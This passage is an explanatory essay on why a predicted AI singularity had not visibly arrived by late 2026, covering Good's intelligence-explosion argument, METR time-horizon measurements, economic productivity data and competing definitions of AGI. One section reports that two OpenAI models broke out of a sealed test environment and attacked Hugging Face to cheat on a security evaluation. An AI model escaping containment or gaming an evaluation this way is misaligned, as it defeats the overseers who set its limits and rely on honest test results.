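# Why the date of an AI singularity is hard to predict, and why it has not happened yet

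## The puzzle and the argument behind it

A technological singularity is a transition to change so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, as the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010), and later writers have used it in several senses, some much stricter than others. Most of these writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the main cause. They think that once machines can think about as well as people, machines will take over building better machines, and the rest of technology and the economy will then advance faster than anyone has experienced. By 2026 a fair number of observers believed that machines could already think about as well as people, and could not see why so little else had changed.

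That summer, the economist Noah Smith described the puzzle in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches or beats people at most mental work, "is certainly here". Yet he also wrote that "the world remains much the same", with people still driving to the office, sitting in front of a computer, scrolling on their phones and collecting a paycheck. Smith saw no serious disruption of employment and only decent growth in productivity. Mathematicians had begun taking their hardest problems to AI, but long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had a decade before.

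Others share Smith's puzzlement. He quotes the science writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged". A man she met at a conference told her that if he had seen today's AI a few years ago, he would have assumed much higher economic growth by now. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking for an hour to Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, then talking to your ten smartest friends and asking which of them is smarter. Sosin thinks superintelligence has arrived and is "somehow, incremental". Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote in the autumn that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the broader economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged".

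### Good's argument

The expectation of an abrupt change goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the steps that Chalmers fills in, the argument runs like this:

1. People build a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
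2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine outdoes every human designer.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design. People designed the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, then to its successor, and so on.
5. If each machine does what it can do, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

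Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a loop and capabilities rise ever faster. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations drop this condition, but Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, keeps it. Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen before 2000, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

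The five steps don't determine the pace, so people added a second argument about speed. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers points out that physical limits rule out infinite speed, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits. If he is right, speed could still rise very steeply before the process stalled.

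His own formulation is much more guarded. It says that human-level AI will lead to AI above human level "soon after", and that this will lead to superintelligence "soon after", unless disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention stops it. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he considers "within years" a reasonable guess. A few years without superintelligence after human-level AI arrives would fit this formulation, so the puzzle of 2026 arises only for those who expected the short version.

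Step 3 also has a gap. "Better" may mean only slightly better, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky himself remarked that many people had questioned Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the loop, includes possible outcomes in which the loop only multiplies the speed of progress, or in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

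Good's machine had to beat everyone at everything, and no one claims that the systems of 2026 do. The argument now starts from a less capable AI. In Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), human-level AI already leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) disputes what it describes as the current default story, in which AI needs only to take over AI R&D for superintelligence in every field to arrive shortly afterwards. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It includes finding better training methods, writing code and running experiments, all of which AI already does in part.

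### Four premises

Four statements, each of which many well-informed people accept, bring the trouble into the open.

1. AI is near human level on most cognitive tasks; that is, it performs them about as well as skilled people do.
2. AI at that level can transform AI research and the economy.
3. What AI can do gets done within a year or two.
4. No such transformation has happened.

The first two claims together imply that existing AI can transform AI research and the economy. If the third is also true, the transformation should arrive within a year or two of the AI that makes it possible. According to the fourth, it has not arrived. So unless AI reached this level only very recently, at least one of the four claims is false.

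Good's argument supports the half of premise 2 that concerns research. The economic half rests on a simpler idea, that a machine will replace a worker if it does the job as well and its owner can copy it. On this reasoning, the forum essay *the future will be weirder than that* predicts unemployment close to 100%, "at minimum", even if AI somehow stopped at the level of a person in the 99th percentile. Few people openly defend premise 3. They tend to assume it without noticing, as Teslo's acquaintance did when he inferred what the growth figures ought to be directly from what AI can do.

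### Why premise 1 is plausible

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. They let people compare AI systems with one another or with human test-takers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers publish a test, AI systems soon learn to do extremely well on it, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores nobody can compare with the old ones. Good scores can also mislead. By 2018 language models had outscored people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

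METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found a way to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Its researchers timed people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated how each model's success rate falls as the human time grows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

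METR's estimates of AI time horizons have risen steeply, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). The last figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

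*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Judgment lagged, as METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

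In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution.

Third, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, after its researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio as 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in R&D, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful,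 and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real gain.

### Why premise 4 is plausible

The economic figures are much less dramatic. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, from early 2026, gives an estimate of about 1.9% for American productivity growth in 2025, just under the long-run average of around 2% and far below the rate during the internet boom. Even that figure overstates AI's contribution as a tool, since much of the growth in output came from building data centres. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of such investment and found underlying productivity gains close to zero. Stephen Messer's *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* still reported no AI boom in the productivity data in October 2026. A large change confined to a few firms would not show up in averages for a whole economy,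 but the kind of upheaval Good had in mind almost certainly would.

### Which premise to give up

Some people reject premise 4. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both spoken as though the singularity had begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are hiring people again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a narrower and better-supported case against the premise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he takes METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that the loop is already speeding up. If he is right, the transformation of AI research has started, but the economic half of the puzzle remains.

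Others doubt premise 1. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than the benchmark trends imply. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, sees large gains in mathematics and coding but little traction in most other jobs.

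Critics dispute Premise 2 for several reasons. Reed denies that automated AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that to transform the economy, AI agents must be not only individually skilled but also good at working together, which most benchmarks do not test. Others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

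Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute premise 3 in *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that a new ability has no economic effect until firms have made many complementary innovations, which happens only as fast as people and institutions can change. Surveys of AI use partly support this argument. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of workers in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents.

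| Explanation | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The transformation has begun, at least inside AI companies | 4: no transformation has happened |
| AI still lacks abilities that real work requires | 1: AI is near human level on most cognitive tasks |
| Steps that nobody has sped up hold back the whole process | 2: AI at that level can transform research and the economy |
| AI improves AI, but the gains shrink from round to round | 2 |
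| Greater intelligence achieves less than people expected | 2 |
| People and institutions adopt AI slowly, or hold it back on purpose | 3: what AI can do gets done within a year or two |

Several of these may be true at once, and explaining both the quiet economy and the lack of an explosion in AI research may well require two of them.

A simpler reply, which keeps all four premises, is that the strongest models are only months old. The public first got access to a model of Fable 5's class in June 2026, which *ai 172 the first fable* treats as the event that mattered that week. The still stronger models behind the speed-up at Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic had not released them when METR reported. If AI came near human level only with Fable 5, the two years that premise 3 allows will not end until the middle of 2028, so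 we should expect an unchanged world in late 2026. The reply is weaker for those who think AI reached that level earlier. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 an AGI when it came out in April 2025, and on his dating the two years end in the spring of 2027.

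## What would count as a singularity, and whether one has begun

The simplest way to resolve the puzzle is to deny premise 4 and say that the transformation has already begun. Altman and Musk both said something like this in 2026, and critics disagreed. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "singularity", which has at least six common meanings. By late 2026 there was a little evidence that a singularity had begun in some of these senses, and none for the others.

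### Six meanings

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it reaches infinity at a definite date, as Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings would after four years. Nobody can observe an infinity, but people can look for growth that leads to one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes tracking an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. If the elasticity stays clearly above 1, the doublings get shorter and capability heads for infinity, unless limits on power, memory or computing hardware stop it first. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) judged that AI and the economy were both growing exponentially, which would mean an elasticity of 1, but added that exponential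 growth now is consistent with a singularity later.

The result depends on how capability is measured, though. A time horizon that doubles every few months has an elasticity of 1, but its logarithm rises linearly and has an elasticity of 0. Until researchers agree on a unit of capability, this sense of singularity is clearly defined but cannot be usefully measured.

Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite. It would show up as AI systems producing better AI systems at a rising pace while people contributed no more than before. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in November fits the first part of that description but not the second, because AI there mainly assisted human researchers.

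Vinge considered it essential to the idea of a singularity that people would no longer be able to foresee what was coming. The idea predates his essay. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. A singularity of this kind has arrived when forecasts based on past trends start to fail badly in many fields at once. Forecasts of AI have arguably failed badly already. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of indicators, describes AI as having advanced since 2021 "at a pace few anticipated". Forecasts of the economy have held up much better, since the July 2026 edition shows American output still growing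 at about its historical average.

Economists who write about a singularity usually mean explosive economic growth. Many writers set the threshold at about 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Nordhaus sets it at 20%, which would double it in just under four. US nonfarm business output grew by 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report on US government data in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. At that rate, output would double in about three decades.

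Technology could also escape human control without an intelligence explosion or unusual growth. The test is whether people try to stop a system and fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group noted that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus adds that a person launched the evaluation and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in.

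So people had not lost control in this sense, although the models did cross a boundary that their makers had set. Marcus also says that people could switch AI off and don't, "mainly because of greed". Some would also call it a loss of control if competition kept every company from using a working off switch.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularize the word, expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. The merger would be evident once people with brain implants plainly out-thought people without them. Marcus says we are clearly not there and that it may take many decades or even centuries. Since Kurzweil did not expect the merger until around 2045, its absence in 2026 is little evidence for or against his prediction.

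### What Altman and Musk claimed

Altman made his remark on the podcast Relentless, in an episode released on 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." He said that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves, and that he had now begun to think about what would come after it.

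Reporters disagreed about what Altman meant. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, understood him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez connected the remark with "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post of June 2025 in which Altman argued that the change would come gradually, with each new ability soon becoming routine. The second reading fits Altman's earlier writing better. Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not claim fully automated self-improvement, and quoted his view that the approach of superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He therefore expects the world to look ordinary even if a singularity has begun.

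Musk had been saying this since January, when his AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round and he told the Moonshots podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. Yet at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he predicted that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or at the latest in 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). He evidently thinks the singularity starts before AI becomes smarter than people.

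In early February, Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in a new social network where AI agents talk to one another (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). By the end of July, his evidence was that AI was "already superhuman at many things" (Axios, 2026, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). That is true of AI in 2026, but chess computers were already superhuman at one thing in the 1990s, so superhuman skill alone does not show that a singularity has begun. Musk's record is another reason for caution. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 passed without it, he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

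### What the critics denied

Marcus first complains that neither man has defined the word. He then considers several meanings and finds that none has been fulfilled, including the age of abundance that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis have promised. He spends the most effort on Good's version, a machine that outdoes the best human at everything. For a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he had listed ten things such a machine should be able to do, and by his own count current AI can do at most two. Altman and Musk could accept this result without retracting anything, because neither had said that such a machine existed, and at Davos Musk had explicitly said it was still to come.

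Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney use a stricter definition in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Their two conditions, taken from Vinge, are that machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and that it must repeatedly improve itself. They think today's systems meet neither condition.

On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. But a model with fixed weights could still take part in an explosion, because in Good's argument each machine designs its successor and never needs to alter itself. Riemer and Peter concede that AI already generates training data and writes code for the systems around it. Their stronger argument is that people start every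 round of improvement, and that each new training run requires human-curated data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

Their other argument is that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and yet fail at tasks that any child can do, so neither can be called more intelligent overall. If this is right, machines can never meet the first condition, and the definition rules out a singularity whatever they go on to do. A better test would be whether AI systems get better results than human researchers when they do the same research.

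The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Altman and Musk describe a process that they think has started and cannot be reversed, while Marcus, Riemer and Peter ask whether an end state has arrived, so all five could be right. Altman's version is also very hard to test, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests, because if daily life may still seem normal, any new AI ability may pass for another sign that the singularity is here. Even if we accept his version, premise 4 still holds, because it is only the claim that research and the economy have not been through a transformation, and one could have started without being complete.

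### Nordhaus's tests

Claims about economic growth are easier to check. The economist William Nordhaus set out to find what the statistics would show if a singularity were approaching. He drafted a paper on this in 2015, revised it in 2017, and still concluded in the published version (Nordhaus, 2021) that the singularity was not near.

He argues that fast progress in computing need not speed up the whole economy, because food and nearly everything else people buy also require labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily computing can replace those other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, firms switch so heavily to the input that is getting cheaper that its share of total cost rises. If it is below 1, that share falls, and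 the slower-growing input eventually limits growth.

Nordhaus's example holds labour constant and lets the productivity of information capital, roughly computers and software, improve by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital gradually takes over production. Once it has done so, and if we ignore wear and tear, the growth rate of output is

g = h + s × (Y/K)

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K itself grows at the rate h, the growth rate keeps rising. In the simulation it goes off the chart after about 70 years. But it remains finite in every year, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model* notes that Nordhaus does not distinguish between this kind of growth and a mathematical singularity. *Nonlinear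 Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) similarly says that "singularity" in the wider literature means little more than extreme exponential growth.

Nordhaus uses the model to derive six signs to look for in American data. The Stanford lab has kept only three of them in its tracker.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding (2017 version) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
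|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1, and the data cannot settle which side | Dropped: hard to estimate reliably and on time |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
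| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped: the ratio might eventually fall in a real transformation |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive, mainly through intellectual property such as software | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss fast productivity growth | Negative: no broad speed-up in industries that use computers | Dropped for now: no regular data |

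Two of the six signs were positive, though Nordhaus calls them only weakly so. The last sign relates to an argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that the statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that bought them would be producing more for no visible reason. He found no widespread pattern of this kind outside the computer industry. Some accounts of the paper list different signs because Nordhaus (2015) had used falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages in place of two of these.

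For the two positive signs, he also estimated how long the wait would be. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the point where capital earns 80% of all income. Capital's share had recently been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate he calculated that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. The newest data give nearly the same date. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nordhaus counts everything that does not go to labour as capital's share, which puts it at 47%. At his rate, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

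The date is probably too late if his model is right, because he draws a straight line through a process that speeds up in the model. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that he relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on a model that makes strong assumptions about how technology works. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the objection to the model. It describes an economy in which AI improves with the data that production generates, and shows that output can become infinite in finite time even if capital and labour do not easily replace each other overall. A singularity could therefore occur in such an economy without the first sign.

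The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tries to depend less on any one model. It tracks twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation, and compares each with the range expected from its history before 2020. A value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% counts as mild. On 1 July 2026, two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, which the lab sums up as "no decisive evidence of transformation". Interest rates were neutral in the tracker's earlier edition and have since moved to mild.

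The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT was released, and the lab's method deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence, so the increases may have the same causes as in the 2000s. Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise in capital's share. Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), the three indicators closest to what people mean by a boom, were all neutral.

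Productivity growth has looked stronger since then, but single quarters are a poor guide. American workers outside farming produced 3.6% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate, while their hours barely rose. Over the twelve months to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported 4.9% growth for the third quarter of 2025, but growth for that whole year was 2.3%, even after an upward revision.

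Over a longer period, productivity growth has improved, averaging 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. It's hard to credit AI with all of the improvement, since the period includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT. Growth also slowed while AI was getting much better, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the latest twelve months.

### Would people inside it notice?

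One answer to these figures is that people who live through a great change often miss it. Historians commonly date the start of the Industrial Revolution in Britain to the second half of the eighteenth century, but the name became common in English only in the 1880s, after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on it. Thomas Malthus, with whom Nordhaus begins his history of pessimism about growth, published his essay on population in 1798, when steam engines had been driving British cotton mills for over a decade. He argued that population growth would keep pulling most people back towards subsistence. Though an able economist, he did not foresee the rise in living standards that was already under way, the greatest up to that time.

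But the Industrial Revolution was slow. Most economic historians estimate that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the first decades, and nobody was compiling national accounts that would have revealed it. The Stanford lab is looking for something at least as significant "but unfolding in a vastly shorter time". An economy that grew by 30% a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, and people would notice the change as it happened.

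The comparison is more useful to someone who claims only that the change has begun. In Nordhaus's simulation, too, decades pass before growth becomes extremely fast. Early on, capital's share of income rises slowly and little else changes, which is roughly what American statistics show in 2026. But they would show the same if capital's share were rising because of housing or something else unconnected with AI. So Altman may be right that we are in the early years of a singularity, but we cannot tell from the economic data.

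Sceptics can reply that the predicted threshold was one people would notice. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to transform society beyond imagining, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break. If the world of 2026 is what the singularity looks like, then the prediction failed. This seems to me a decisive reply to anyone who says that the predicted transformation has already happened.

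It is less effective against the claim that AI has crossed the threshold and the consequences are still to come. In Good's argument, AI reaches a certain level first and changes the world afterwards, and Chalmers allowed decades between the two. Outsiders might also not see the earliest effects, because these would appear in the AI companies' own research. METR could find the speed-up at Anthropic only because the company let it see internal data. The public could easily miss the first few months of an intelligence explosion, but it is very unlikely that they would keep missing it for years.

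But anyone who makes this argument has accepted premise 4. If the transformation has begun but has not yet changed the economy, something must be delaying its effects, and that delay must be explained by the other three premises or by how recently the strongest models appeared. Musk's claim can be tested soon because he expects AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027, whereas Altman gave no such date.

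## What "near human level" means and leaves out

If AI has not yet transformed research or the economy, perhaps premise 1 is false, and AI does not perform about as well as skilled people on most cognitive tasks. People who accept the premise usually cite test scores, while those who reject it usually cite jobs that AI can't do. Both can have their facts right, because "human level" has several definitions, and the AI systems of late 2026 meet some of them and fall well short of others.

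### What people mean by human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of how human mental abilities divide up. Psychologists derived the theory from over a century of test results, and most professional intelligence tests now follow it. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory, such as reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision. An AI can earn up to 10% for each, and a score of 100% means it is AGI. The score doesn't include physical skills or economic value.

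*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, says it is an advantage that psychologists fixed the list of abilities beforehand. Nobody can quietly drop an ability because AI turns out to be bad at it. But the definition doesn't settle whether an AI qualifies if it performs well when prompted but never takes on anything by itself.

The researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, cares more about learning. In his view, someone who has practised a task a million times has shown skill but not necessarily intelligence, which depends on how quickly they learn the next task. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Efficiency here mainly means how much experience the learner needs. By this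 measure, a child who works out a new board game in five minutes could rank above an AI that needed thousands of games, even if the AI ended up the stronger player.

A third definition is based on whole jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI", rather than AGI, to mean a system that does almost every task, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than people. They also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

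The economic half of the puzzle depends on the third definition, at least for desk jobs. A system that can pass the accountancy exams can't replace an accountant unless it can also do the accounts. A job includes tasks that an exam can contain, but it also involves working out what needs doing, asking for missing information, noticing mistakes and getting better with practice.

### The case that AI is already there

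The best-known argument for premise 1 is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026. They answer yes, writing that "The evidence is clear". They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and they propose judging machines the way we judge each other. We can't see another person's general intelligence directly, so we infer it from what they say and do, and we become more confident as the evidence gets more impressive.

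Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that the four authors use. The lowest is roughly what Alan Turing had in mind in 1950, namely basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it.

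An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of the evidence for human-level AI. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Language models have also won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed. The conclusion, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence. Noema's earlier essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* reached the same conclusion by comparing language models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do anything, and the essay treats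 that generality as the important step.

A philosophical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the Nature article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same. The distinction is central to the puzzle of why the world has not changed. A bright eighteen-year-old has general intelligence, but no law firm would let her run a merger. So Chen and his colleagues could be right about general intelligence even if AI cannot do skilled people's work.

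The evidence also consists largely of AI's best results. A gold medal in mathematics doesn't show whether the winner can remember yesterday's conversation. Defenders of the article could answer that some people with brain injuries can't form new memories, and we don't deny that they have general intelligence. That seems right to me, but most of them can't hold down an ordinary job either.

### How an average can hide a zero

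The ten-ability score shows how uneven AI was in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last column shows a made-up AI that is perfect at everything except storing new memories.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Made-up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
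| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **90** |

GPT-5 did best at facts, text and mathematics, which the internet is full of. Its total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it got no better at storing memories, which it would need to recall the name of someone it met yesterday or stick to a format that the user explained on Monday. The hypothetical AI would have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, an AI that scores 90% but can't store memories. It would suffer from "amnesia", and its users would have to explain everything again each time. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

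Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, attributes the problem to the equal weights. An AI that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent. Changing the weights would help only a little, though, because a strength can make up for a weakness in any weighted average.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each on a scale from 0 to 100, then

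A(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p = 1, A(p) is the ordinary average. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. As p approaches 0, A(p) approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. As p falls far below 0, A(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final score is the average of A(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% instead of the 58% that Fourati takes as its plain average. The made-up AI drops from 90% to about 37%.

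The exact figures are not very reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. This gives the made-up AI a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing them with 1 would give 63%. The exercise does show that a claim like "90% of the way to human level" depends heavily on whether one ability can make up for the lack of another. In most jobs, extra skill at mathematics can't replace memory.

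### From test questions to finished work

Several groups have therefore tried to test AI on work itself. OpenAI built one such test, GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's document with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

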